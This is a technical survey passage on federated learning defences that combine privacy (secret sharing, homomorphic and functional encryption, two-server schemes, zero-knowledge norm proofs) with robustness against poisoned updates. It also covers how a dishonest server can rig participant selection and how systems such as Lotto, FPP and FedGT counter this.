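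With 100 participants, 10 Byzantine, 10 dropouts and 5 colluders, τ can be at most 11 if each update stays in one piece. Cutting each update into five parts shortens the shares but lowers the limit to 5, which makes the weighting rule cruder.

ByITFL also avoids commitments, which a powerful enough computer could break. Instead, each participant's shares include extra values that every pair of holders can compare to detect inconsistencies. The resulting privacy holds regardless of an attacker's computing power, even if the server pools its information with T participants. But the extra messages add more traffic than the packing saves, so ByITFL sends more data than BREA.

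LoByITFL reduces the traffic with the help of a trusted third party, which is needed only once, before training. It hands out shares of random numbers and their products. Suppose the participants hold shares of 5 and 9 and want shares of the product. The third party has given them shares of 2, 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. They reveal only the differences 5 − 2 = 3 and 9 − 3 = 6, which say nothing about 5 and 9 because the 2 and 3 were random. The product is then

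3 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 6 = 45

In this formula, only the second 3 in 3 × 3, the 2 and the last 6 are secret. The participants therefore never have to multiply two secret numbers, and the degree doesn't rise.

### Approximate coded computing

Exact arithmetic on shares is poorly suited to medians, which require comparing hidden numbers. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, GPBACC, that accepts a small error to make such rules usable. It works with ordinary decimal numbers instead of arithmetic modulo a prime.

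Each participant draws a smooth curve that passes through its model's weights at one point and through random noise at several others. The curve's values at further points are the shares. Each holder applies the median, or any other rule, to the shares it has received as if they were models. The server then draws a smooth curve through the holders' answers and reads its value at the point where the original weights were. This value is roughly what the rule would have produced on the real weights, and the server doesn't need to see any distances or scores to get it.

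In GPBACC, however, every share is as long as the model. The general method can shorten shares by packing several parts into one curve, but for federated learning Martínez-Luaña and colleagues set K, the number of parts, to 1, which keeps the decoding simple.

They trained a digit classifier for ten rounds. In one test, the attackers added random noise to their models:

| Rule | No attack, unprotected | No attack, GPBACC | Noise attack, unprotected | Noise attack, GPBACC |
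|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.6% | 98.5% | 63.4% | 59.0% |
| Median | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Krum | 97.7% | 95.0% | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

The median and multi-Krum lose less than one percentage point. Krum loses more because it keeps a single model and small errors in the distances can change which one it picks. A label-flipping attack was too weak to reveal differences between the rules, since even the unprotected average reached 98.3%.

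The noise in the shares limits what colluders can learn but, unlike Shamir's scheme, doesn't reduce it to zero. Participants may also lie about the results they compute. The paper's methods for finding such liars apply to a different setting, in which one data owner hands out work to others. In the federated version, robust rules protect against poisoned models, but nothing checks the results the server receives. Shahul and Harshan's work on FORTA suggests this matters, because attackers there could disguise false shares as rounding errors.

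### Shrinking updates before comparing them

Estimating the distance between two updates doesn't require sending every entry. If the difference is again (3, 4), giving each entry a random sign and adding them up yields 7 or −1, apart from the overall sign. The squares of these sums are 49 and 1, and their average is 25, the correct squared distance. The square of a single sum is a poor estimate, but the average of the squares of many independent sums is a good one.

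This method is called random projection. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which the number of sums needed depends on the desired precision but not on the length of the update. With normally distributed random factors instead of signs, 5,000 sums are enough to estimate all 780 distances between 40 participants to within 10%, with a probability of at least 99%, whether the updates have a million entries or a billion.

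Projection works well on secret shares because it only requires multiplying them by known numbers and adding the results. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) applies it to shares held by two servers. Both servers generate the same random factors from a common seed, so they can shrink their shares without exchanging data. Methods that tailor the projection to the updates would have to multiply hidden numbers together, which could add more traffic than it saves. The dimension-compression scheme also uses two servers.

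Projection makes distances easier to compute, but participants still have to share their full updates so the server can recover their sum. The random factors must stay secret until the participants have shared their updates. If an attacker knew in advance that the only projection would be the sum of two entries, it could add 100 to one and subtract 100 from the other without changing any computed distance.

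Egger and Bitar reduce traffic by shrinking each update. Their main protocol, which mixes each update with its nearest neighbours to cope with uneven data, needs more traffic than BREA. To offset this, participants can estimate their gradients along a few random directions known to everyone. For each direction, a participant moves the model slightly forwards and backwards, measures the error both times, and calculates the slope. It needs to share only the slopes, because the server knows the directions and can rebuild the update from both. An attacker can't add anything to the update outside these directions, because the model moves only along them.

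In the digit test with 40 participants, 64 slopes replaced the 7,840 entries of a full gradient. Under the Fall of Empires attack, multi-Krum reached 48.4% with slopes and 45.5% with full gradients. When neighbour mixing was added, it reached 54.9% with slopes and 60.0% with full gradients. Egger and Bitar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using only five slopes per round. That run had 15 participants, 3 of them Byzantine, and took 20,000 rounds.

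## What do encryption, two servers and proofs offer instead?

In BREA, ByzSecAgg and RFLPA, the participants compare the updates. Other designs have one or more servers compare them, or replace the comparison with a simpler check on each update or device.

### Calculating with encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. ShieldFL (2022) uses this to defend against poisoning, with two servers that together measure the cosine similarity of encrypted updates. Its encryption method, Paillier, encrypts one number at a time, so an update with 100,000 entries needs 100,000 encryptions. *FheFL* (Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues, 2023) instead uses CKKS, which can encrypt 8,192 numbers at once, so the same update needs only 13 encryptions. It also uses only one server.

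In a simplified version, with whole numbers modulo 1,000 and the public number 123, a participant encrypts a value by adding 123 times its secret key and a small random error:

| | Value | Secret key | Error | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 912 |
| Participant 2 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 524 |

The server adds 912 and 524 modulo 1,000 to get 436. To decrypt this, it needs only the sum of the keys, 11. It subtracts 123 × 11, which is 353 modulo 1,000, and gets 83, close to the true sum of 80. The participants hide their individual keys behind pairwise masks like those in SecAgg, so the server learns the 11 but not the 7 or the 4. Without the errors, simple algebra could reveal the keys. Real systems scale the values up so that the errors hardly matter, and use long polynomials instead of single numbers.

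FheFL doesn't reject any updates. It gives long ones less weight:

weight of update i = (1 − dᵢ / sum of all d) / (N − 1)

where dᵢ is the squared length of update i. If ten participants all send updates of length 1, each gets a weight of 0.1. If one of them sends an update of length 3 instead, its weight falls to (1 − 9/18)/9, or about 0.056. A lone attacker facing nine honest updates of length 1 can never move the average by more than 1/6, however long its update.

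Two attackers can get around this. Their shares of the total squared length add up to at most 1, so their weights add up to at least 1/9. If both send the same update of length 1,000, they move the average by about 111. Rahulamathavan and colleagues avoid this case by considering only data poisoning and assuming a limit on the length of the resulting updates.

The tests of the weighting used unencrypted updates, with two attackers among the ten participants in each round. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 categories, the attackers swapped the labels for chairs and couches. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time with the new weights, 62.4% with plain averaging and 70.3% with Krum. The formula hardly explains why the new weights did so much better, because it can reduce the two attackers' combined weight from a fifth to a ninth at most.

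Encrypting the gradients for all 9.5 million parameters of the CIFAR-100 network would take 1,162 ciphertexts per participant in every round. Rahulamathavan and colleagues consider this impractical and encrypt only the 4,000 to 8,000 gradients nearest the input, which fit into one ciphertext. The server can read the rest. With this partial encryption, a well-known attack failed to rebuild the training images, but that is little evidence that attacks designed to work with the later layers would also fail. Accuracy still fell by up to 2.7 percentage points with the more precise settings and by up to 6.5 with the faster ones.

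The published algorithm also leaves a problem with decryption unsolved. Adding up the keys works because every ciphertext uses the same public number, 123 in the example. To compute squared lengths and apply the weights, the server has to multiply ciphertexts, which replaces the common number with a different one for each participant. The sum of the keys then no longer decrypts the sum of the values.

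### Keys that unlock one calculation

*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one particular calculation and nothing else. Suppose part of a participant's model is (3, 4) and the matching part of the shared model is (2, 1). The key reveals only their inner product, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, to the server.

With arithmetic modulo 225, which is 15², the participant can encode a number x as 16ˣ, which always equals 1 + 15x. So 3 becomes 46 and 4 becomes 61. The participant hides these by multiplying them by random powers of another number, here 143:

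- 46 × 143¹ = 53
- 61 × 143³ = 2

The server raises each ciphertext to the power of the matching entry in the shared model and multiplies the results, which gives 53² × 2¹ = 218. The participant sends the server a single key, 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The server then divides 218 by 143⁵ to get 151, which is 1 + 15 × 10. It has learned the 10, but with realistically large numbers it couldn't work out the 3 or the 4.

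SRFed does this separately for each layer, which helps when an attacker has changed only one. The server gets one number per layer from each participant, groups participants with similar numbers, and drops the group whose members are least alike. The participants then send keys that unlock only the sum of the remaining models.

Lu tested the system on very uneven MNIST data with 20 participants, half of them attackers who labelled zeros as fours. The model still recognized 70% of zeros. Under six other methods, it recognized almost none, even though overall accuracy stayed above 80%. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, SRFed did better than the others but got steadily worse as the share of attackers grew.

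The grouping rule assumes that malicious models vary more than honest ones, but attackers who work together can all send the same model. They then form the tightest possible group, and the server drops honest participants instead. FoolsGold looks for this kind of similarity.

A full training run on MNIST took 28.7 hours with SRFed and 67.7 hours with ShieldFL. SRFed reduced the server's computation from 52.0 hours to 9.1 but lengthened local training, including encryption, from 14.2 hours to 19.5. It assumes that the server follows the protocol. Like FheFL, it also needs every participant in the round to send its key, because the keys contain pairwise masks and neither system has SecAgg's procedure for removing leftover masks.

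### Hiding a comparison behind a random factor

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over two or more servers and aims to keep updates private if at least one of them is honest. Each server holds part of the decryption key, so all of them are needed to decrypt anything. The participants multiply their encrypted updates by a random factor r that no server knows. The servers then calculate distances or differences on the encrypted values and decrypt the results.

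If r is 1,000 and two entries differ by 0.02, the servers see a difference of 20. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which of two values is larger, so the servers can sort the results as ordinary numbers. They can therefore use the trimmed mean, which is poorly suited to secret shares, as well as Krum and FLTrust.

The servers also check each other's calculations against commitments that the participants publish. If a calculation doesn't match, an honest server stops the round. With Krum, the servers run one test for every entry of every pair of updates, or 495 million tests for 100 participants and 100,000 parameters.

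But multiplying every entry by the same factor doesn't hide much. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt each entry of an update multiplied by r and by the matching entry of the reference update. They know the reference, so they can divide it out and get the whole update multiplied by r, which is enough to rebuild training data. If r is 1,000, the gradients in the first section's example become 8, 28, 20 and 40, and dividing the first three by the last still gives the pixel values. The privacy proof fails to rule this out because it deals with each entry separately.

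A participant that colludes with a server could also find r by dividing a result by its own value. To prevent this, Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each result. But this amount must be too small to change the order of any two values, so the colluder can still estimate r closely. If r is a million and the smallest difference that matters is 0.001, the added amount must stay below 500. A colluder whose entry is 0.2 then sees a number between 200,000 and 200,500, and dividing it by 0.2 gives r to within 0.25%.

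The commitments are another leak, because anyone can test guesses against them, as in BREA.

In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was around 90% without attackers and fell only slightly when 40% of participants were malicious. Separate runs tested two attacks, one of them a backdoor, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a backdoor worked. Traffic depends heavily on the rule. For 200 participants and 100,000 parameters, a simple limit on the length of updates required 0.005 GB, FLTrust 0.5 GB, the trimmed mean 5.9 GB and Krum 26.2 GB.

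### Two servers that don't collude

Two servers can also compare updates without homomorphic encryption. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. For example, a participant working modulo 17 could split 5 into 12 and 10, because their sum, 22, wraps around to 5. Neither server can learn anything about the 5 from its part alone.

Splitting each update between two servers removes two of BREA's difficulties. Any two numbers are valid shares of something, so a participant can't hand out inconsistent shares. It can't lie about distances either, because the servers compute them. Phones can leave once they have sent their two shares. But everyone has to trust that the servers won't combine their shares, which would let them read every update, however many participants are honest. The two servers would therefore have to belong to organizations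 with good reason not to cooperate.

The servers can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every multiplication. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* measured this overhead with 32 participants and a network of 11 million parameters. One round of private multi-Krum took more than four hours and generated 16,141 GB of traffic between the servers. ABBR, the system introduced in that paper, first shrinks the updates by random projection, which cut the time to 132 seconds and the traffic to 3.7 GB.

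With 20% attackers, the multi-Krum filter was about as accurate on shrunken updates as on full ones, although these tests left out the private computation. ABBR assumes that both servers follow the protocol, so a false result from either one might go unnoticed.

ELSA (2023) protects updates even if one of its two servers is malicious, but it checks only the updates' length. Kasyap and colleagues tested it with 200 participants and 500,000 parameters. Each participant needed 38 seconds and sent 258 MB, and each server sent 12.8 GB. Their own system, which enforces a similarly simple limit, needed 0.7 seconds and 20 MB per participant.

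### Proving that an update is small

A participant can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update stays within a norm bound, which is a limit on the update's length. Such a proof lets others verify a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data.

Suppose a participant has committed to the number 5 as 7⁵ = 13 modulo 311 and wants to prove that the hidden number is between 0 and 7. It writes 5 in binary, as 101, and commits to each digit, which gives 7, 1 and 7. The digits stand for fours, twos and ones, so anyone can check that

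7⁴ × 1² × 7¹ = 13

The participant also proves that each commitment hides a 0 or a 1, as voters do in Benaloh's election scheme. Three binary digits can't make a number larger than 7, so the hidden number must be in range. Real proofs include a random number in every commitment, as Pedersen's scheme does, because otherwise anyone could see which digits are 1.

The participant proves that a whole update is short by showing that the squares of its entries add up to less than the limit. Range proofs for the individual entries would also stop attackers from disguising huge numbers by making them wrap around, which BREA and RFLPA allow.

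RoFL (2021), EIFFeL (2022) and ACORN (2023) add proofs or similar checks to secure aggregation with a single server. In the comparison by Kasyap and colleagues, only ACORN also withstands a malicious server. They measured the cost of RoFL and ELSA alongside their own system, so these figures come from a competitor:

| Parameters | RoFL | ELSA | PRoVeFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s, 0.8 GB | 1.9 s, 0.9 GB | 0.7 s, 0.001 GB |
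| 273,000 | 2,229 s, 3.8 GB | 7.3 s, 7.3 GB | 0.9 s, 0.006 GB |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s, 11.4 GB | 18.1 s, 18.1 GB | 1.1 s, 0.016 GB |

### What a norm bound stops and what it lets through

Suppose 100 participants take part, honest updates all have length 1 and point the same way, and the bound is 1.5. One attacker, which could otherwise move the average as far as it liked, can now contribute at most 1.5/100 = 0.015. If all the attackers push in the opposite direction as hard as they can, the average update becomes:

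| Attackers among 100 | Length of the average update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 |

A few attackers only slow the training down, 40 bring it to a halt, and more than 40 reverse it.

An attacker can move the model further by taking part in every round. Late in training, honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker could add 0.015 each time. After 67 rounds it would have moved the model by a distance of 1, provided that honest updates didn't undo the change.

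A length, like a distance, can hide a large change in one entry. In an honest update of length 1 with a million entries, a typical entry is 0.001, but an attacker can put its whole allowance of 1.5 into one. After averaging, that entry still changes by 0.015, which is 15 times the typical honest change. Limiting each entry to 0.003 would prevent this but would allow an update of length 3.

After filtering, ABBR shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median to the length of the shortest one. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold filtered out none of the malicious updates in a backdoor attack, which succeeded 92% of the time. Adding ABBR's shrinking cut the success rate to 2.7%, even though the same updates got through. Shrinking helped little against label flipping, which doesn't depend on unusually long updates. On a harder set of photos, it raised FoolsGold's accuracy from 49.8% to 51.3%,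 while multi-Krum reached 57.4%.

The right bound also changes during training. If honest updates shrink to a length of 0.1 and the bound stays at 1.5, one attacker can have as much influence as 15 honest participants. Lowering the bound too far would exclude honest participants whose data are unusual. ABBR recalculates the median in every round, but Kasyap and colleagues criticize ELSA, EIFFeL and ACORN for judging updates against the previous model instead of the current round's updates.

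### Keys that vouch for data

Another approach is to check the training data before it can affect an update. *Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning* (Jodayree, 2023) proposes an encrypted verification key for each data file on a participant's device. The key contains a password that changes each round and a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the file did. The participant sends the key to the server, which decrypts it, requests part of the file and checks that it matches the key. If it doesn't, the server can exclude the participant before training starts.

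In Jodayree's tests, the program accepted an unchanged text file in all 100 runs and detected a modified one. Jodayree notes that an attacker could escape detection by changing only characters that the key doesn't cover. For example, a key that covered eight characters of a 1,000-character file would miss a single changed character 99.2% of the time.

Jodayree calculates the total traffic as 3 × N × δ × y bits for N participants with δ files each and keys of y bits. With 1,000 participants, 1,000 files each and 64-bit keys, this comes to a modest 24 MB. But part of this traffic consists of pieces of the files themselves, which federated learning is supposed to keep on the device. Sixty-four bits can hold eight characters of text, which is enough for some people's entire password.

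A matching key shows that a file hasn't changed since someone created the key. This helps if malware tampers with an honest person's photos between rounds. But a match doesn't show that the file was clean to begin with, so an attacker who labels sevens as ones before registering the file will pass every check.

The key also doesn't connect the file to the update. An attacker can keep a clean file on the device, pass the check, and then send −54 as in the first section. To rule this out, the participant would have to prove that it had computed the update correctly from that file, and even then the file could contain poisoned data. Data also change in normal use, as people type messages and take photos. Each new file needs a new key, which gives the attacker another chance to register bad data.

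Keys that identify devices have the same limitation. SecAgg's registered signing keys stop a server from impersonating participants, and a similar key could keep out unauthorized devices. But an authorized participant may be malicious, and malware can use the key on an honest person's phone. The signature is valid in both cases because it shows who sent an update, not how they produced it.

### Who must be trusted and what the systems check

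| System | What privacy depends on | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldFL | Two servers don't collude | Direction of each update |
| FheFL | The server follows the protocol, and at least two participants don't collude with it | Length of each update |
| SRFed | The server follows the protocol and doesn't collude with participants | Direction of each layer |
| PRoVeFL | At least one server is honest, though the random factor leaks even then | Distances, individual entries or directions, depending on the rule; also the servers' calculations |
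| ELSA | At least one of two servers is honest | Length of each update |
| ABBR | Both servers follow the protocol and don't collude | Distances or angles between updates, then their length |
| RoFL, EIFFeL | The server follows the protocol | Whether each update obeys a fixed limit |
| ACORN | Enough participants don't collude with the server, which may be malicious | Whether each update obeys a fixed limit |
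| Verification key | The server doesn't misuse the pieces of data it receives | Whether a data file has changed |

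## Who decides which devices take part, and can that choice be rigged?

The server usually chooses each round's participants from a much larger population of clients, and filters such as multi-Krum then discard some of the participants' updates. Most filters tolerate only a limited number of attackers, and masks and secret shares protect updates against only a limited number of colluders. The chosen group can exceed these limits by chance or because a dishonest server selected it for that purpose.

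### How many attackers a random draw lets in

The main experiments with BREA used 40 participants and allowed for 12 Byzantine ones. Suppose 20% of all clients are malicious and an honest server draws 40 clients at random each round. It draws 8 attackers on average, but the probability of drawing more than 12 in any one round is about 4%. After 16 rounds, the limit has more likely than not been exceeded at least once, and after 100 rounds the probability is about 99%.

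Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many participants are enough to prevent this. Let b be the share of malicious clients in the population, and let a be the larger share that the filter tolerates in a round. All R rounds stay within the limit with probability at least p if

N ≥ ln(R / (1 − p)) / D, where D = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

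D measures how far apart the two shares are. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server wants to be 99% sure of getting through 1,000 rounds, it needs:

| Share of attackers the filter tolerates | Participants per round |
|---|---|
| 30% (as in BREA's experiments) | 409 |
| 40% | 111 |
| just under 50% | 52 |

The condition is somewhat conservative, so slightly smaller groups may also work. Larger groups require much more computation in schemes that compare every pair of updates. With 409 participants, the server must compute 83,436 distances, compared with 780 for 40 participants.

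### How a dishonest server packs a round

A dishonest server can choose the participants itself instead of leaving the selection to chance. Jiang and colleagues give the example of 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. The other 1,000 are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred participants, so the server can pick one victim and make every other participant an accomplice. In the SecAgg example, if two of the three participants tell the server their updates, 3 and 5, it can subtract them from the sum, 16, and get the victim's 8, even though the masks work as designed.

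The accomplices can be fake devices. According to *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google researchers once added 189 of them to the training of the company's keyboard for a research project. If every participant except the victim is fake and sends zeros, the sum is the victim's update. In the paper's simulated rounds of 50 participants, the server also manipulated the model to make it leak data. When all the others were fake, the server could isolate 87% of the victim's training examples, though noise blurred them. That share fell to 40% with 10 honest participants, including the victim, and to zero with 40.

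A server can also target someone without accomplices, using a two-round attack that Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) describe in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*. The server first selects the victim with a group of others, then selects the same group without the victim. If the shared model has barely changed, the others send nearly the same values both times, so the difference between the two sums is roughly the victim's model. In a test with six participants per round, an attacker using this estimate could correctly tell whether a given photo was in the victim's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

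Accomplices can also weaken the noise that some systems add to protect the sum. In distributed differential privacy, each participant adds a small amount of noise, and only the total is large enough to hide one person's contribution. Apart from a tiny chance of failure, that person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. Jiang and colleagues simulated 700 clients, 70 of whom took part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of the participants, too few to break the masks, secretly left out their noise, ε rose from the planned 6 to 11.8. This raised the maximum factor from about 400 to about 133,000.

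*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) pointed out that participants have to trust the server to form groups fairly. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argued that secure aggregation can't withstand a fully malicious server without a trusted third party. In *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022), Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues used a different way of adding noise to try to protect honest clients even if the server favours compromised devices or simulates fake ones. Lotto, a system by Jiang and colleagues, takes most of the choice of participants away from the server.

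### Lotto: clients that select themselves

In Lotto, each client draws a random number to find out whether it may take part. Others must be able to check the draw, or clients colluding with an attacker would always claim to have been selected. Lotto therefore uses a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose random-looking output comes with a proof that the client computed it correctly.

The numbers from the Diffie–Hellman example show how this can work. Everyone knows the base 3 and the prime 17, and a client with the secret key 6 has the public key 3⁶ = 15 modulo 17. A public formula turns the round number into another number, say 5. The client raises 5 to its secret key and gets 5⁶ = 2 modulo 17, which is its draw for this round. It then proves, without revealing the 6, that the same exponent turns 3 into 15 and 5 into 2. Only one exponent fits the public key, so the client can't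 draw again to get a different result. Nobody else can predict the draw without the secret key.

Suppose there are 100,000 clients, the server wants 200 participants, and draws range from 0 to 999,999. A round of selection goes like this:

1. The server announces the round number and the size of the population.
2. Each client computes its draw and volunteers if the result is below 2,600. On average, 260 clients do.
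3. The server removes volunteers at random until 200 are left. It sends these participants the full list, with everyone's draws and proofs.
4. Each participant checks that it is on the list, that the list has exactly 200 entries, that every draw is valid and below 2,600, and that the round number is new. If any check fails, it leaves.
5. The participants sign the list they received. The server passes on the signatures, and each participant confirms that everyone has signed the same list.

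The server aims for an average of 260 volunteers, 30% more than the 200 it needs, because the number varies. If it aimed for an average of 200, it would fall short about half the time. Aiming for 260 reduces this to less than once in 10,000 rounds.

A dishonest server can cheat by removing only honest volunteers when it cuts the surplus. If 5% of clients are accomplices, about 13 of the 260 volunteers will be accomplices. Removing 60 honest volunteers leaves those 13 among 200 participants, or 6.5%. In general, the server can raise the expected share of accomplices by a factor of at most about 1.3.

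The server could gain much more by lying about the size of the population. If it claimed only 10,000 clients, the threshold would rise to 26,000 and about 2,600 clients would volunteer, 130 of them accomplices. The server could keep all 130 and fill the other 70 places with honest clients. In Lotto, each client therefore refuses to take part if the announced population is below a minimum fixed in advance.

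Adding accomplices after the selection doesn't help the server, because in SecAgg honest participants exchange secrets only with the holders of keys on the signed list. If the server pretends that many honest participants have dropped out, too few remain to recover the sum, and the round fails.

Jiang and colleagues also considered having the server compute the draws from public keys. Participants could check these draws too, but the server could predict years in advance when a particular person would be drawn, and keep that person whenever it removed surplus participants. The researchers therefore recommend letting clients draw for themselves, although this takes slightly longer.

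In a population of 200,000 with 1,000 accomplices and rounds of 200 participants, the calculated probability that accomplices make up more than 5% of a round is about one in 8 million with Lotto. A server free to choose the participants could exceed 5% in every round. In the same setting, the privacy budget ε for a complete training run is 1.8 with Lotto and 265 without it.

Lotto needs a trusted registry that records clients' identities and generates their keys. If clients generated their own keys, dishonest ones could keep generating them until they found some that would get them selected. Lotto keeps the proportion of dishonest clients among participants close to that in the population, but can't push it lower. Poisoners can't volunteer more often than anyone else, but if 20% of clients are malicious, 4% of random draws of 40 clients still contain more malicious clients than BREA can tolerate.

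### Choosing the most useful clients

Random selection wastes time on slow phones and on clients with little to teach the model. Oort, a widely used alternative, scores each client by its data and its speed:

score = n · √(mean squared loss) · (target time / actual time)^c

Here n is the client's number of training examples, and the loss measures how badly the current model does on them. The last factor is a penalty that applies only to clients that miss the target time, and c sets how harsh it is. A client with 100 examples and a loss of 2 on each scores 200. If it takes twice the target time and c is 2, its score drops to 50.

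A dishonest client can get selected by reporting a high loss, which nobody can check without its data, or by actually having fast hardware. Lotto therefore uses the scores only to exclude the worst clients, then draws at random from the rest. The recommended version excludes any client that is among the slowest 20% or among the 20% with the least useful data.

In tests with 700 clients, this method reached the target accuracy 1.6 to 3 times as fast as purely random selection. It matched Oort on one dataset and was 1.1 times as fast on the other two. But the simulated population suited the method, because only a few clients were very slow. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the worst clients helps less when most are poor and only a few are good.

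The server can also cheat by excluding only honest clients. If 5% of the population are accomplices and the server removes 20%, the accomplices' share rises to 6.25%. If it removes 75%, their share rises to 20%. Clients insist on a minimum population, which limits how many the server can remove.

### Public randomness and random groups

Nguyen and colleagues proposed self-selection with verifiable random functions two years before Lotto, using a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The server records a fingerprint of the list of registered keys on the ledger. Each round's random input comes from recent blocks, so nobody can search in advance for keys that will win. Clients with low enough draws send them to the server, which records a fingerprint of the list of winners. If the server leaves out a winner, that client can post its proof on the ledger, and the server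 must then include it.

Lotto gives an omitted volunteer no such remedy and only limits how much the server can gain by leaving people out. The blockchain version, however, has to wait for new blocks twice in each round, and the number of participants varies. It also assumes that the server follows the rest of the training protocol. The server compiles the list of registered keys, and nothing in the protocol stops it from adding fake clients.

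ClusterGuard, the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, uses verifiable randomness to divide participants into groups. Each participant publishes a random number with a proof. Everyone combines the numbers into one total, then assigns each participant to a group by applying a public formula to the total, the round number and the participant's identity. Secure aggregation runs separately in each group, so the server sees one sum per group. The server compares these sums with an update computed from its own clean data, much as FLTrust does, and discards suspicious groups.

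The grouping is harder to rig if participants can't choose their numbers. In Zhao and colleagues' summary of the protocol, each number is the output of a verifiable random function for that round. But in their detailed description, participants pick their numbers freely, and the proof shows only who sent them. An attacker who waited for everyone else's numbers could then try many of its own until it got the groups it wanted. Even if the numbers are fixed, accomplices can decide whether to send them. Ten accomplices who see the other numbers first can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 totals. Lotto avoids this problem because a client's draw doesn't depend on anyone else's.

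Filtering whole groups also discards updates from honest participants. Suppose 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, form 25 groups of four. On average, about 10 groups contain no attacker. If the server rejects all the others, it loses about 40 of the 80 honest updates. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that with 20% malicious clients, the model was about as accurate as without an attack.

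### Remembering who caused trouble

A server that runs many rounds can also keep a record of its clients and avoid those that seem to do harm. Most reputation systems require the server to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) presents FPP, a method that evaluates whole rounds instead.

Every client starts with a reputation of 1. Before each round, the server picks nine clients, favouring those with higher reputations, and asks them to report the current model's loss on their own data. If the average loss is more than 25% above the last approved value, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the previous round by 0.85. Otherwise, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. The six clients that reported the highest losses then train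 the model.

An honest client's score drops to 0.85 if it trains alongside an attacker, then returns to 1 after one good round. An attacker's score falls to about 0.2 after it ruins ten rounds in a row. In tests with 11 honest clients and one that sent random noise, FPP reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without the attack, while plain averaging failed completely.

But the attacker in that test did not try to protect its reputation. Since one good round cancels one penalty, an attacker that behaves well every other time never has a reputation below 0.85. Attackers can also exploit the reported losses. If eight honest clients report a loss of 1 and an attacker reports 4, the average is 1.33. If the last approved value was 1, the server throws away a good model and penalizes the clients that trained it. The high loss also helps the attacker get chosen for training.

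*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) also relies on reported losses but tracks each client separately. If a client's loss jumps, or stays high without changing, the server gives its updates less weight for several rounds instead of excluding it. With five clients, one of them malicious, this raised accuracy on MNIST digits from 41% to 84%. However, the method detected the attacker by its strange reported losses, so it would miss one that poisoned its update but reported a steadily falling loss.

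Other recent systems choose devices by practical factors as well as reputation. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), where devices train together without a central server, the device that starts a round ranks the others by a score based on hardware (40%), reputation (30%), spare capacity (20%) and network speed (10%). An attacker with ideal hardware, no other work and a perfect connection scores 0.7 even with zero reputation, which can be enough to beat an honest but slow device. The system also weights updates by reputation, so this attacker's update wouldn't count, but the attacker would still take up a place in the round.

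*VARS-FL* (2026) bases a client's reputation on how much the client has reduced the model's error on validation data over time. It aims to find helpful clients when data are uneven, which distance-based filters do badly. But the server needs to see the effect of each client's update to credit that client, so the method is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

### Testing clients in overlapping groups

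*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies an idea from medicine to sums of updates. Laboratories save tests by mixing samples from several patients, because a negative result means that nobody in the group is infected.

Suppose nine clients are arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns, and the server receives one sum for each row and one for each column. If only the second row and the third column look poisoned, the attacker is the client where they cross. With two attackers in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns look poisoned, and they cross at four clients, so the server has to estimate which of the four are most likely to be the attackers.

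The server can subtract one group's sum from another's, so privacy depends on how the groups overlap. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, arranged so that no combination of the sums isolates fewer than four clients. This gives clients the same privacy as secure aggregation with four participants rather than 15.

The server tests each group's combined model on 100 clean examples, treats the best-performing groups as free of attackers, and works out whom to exclude. It did this only once per training run. In one test on CIFAR-10, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer:

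| Defence | Horses mistaken for deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| RFA, a median computed with secure aggregation | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, excluding the estimated number of attackers | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, excluding everyone above a level of suspicion | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Excluding exactly the five attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% |

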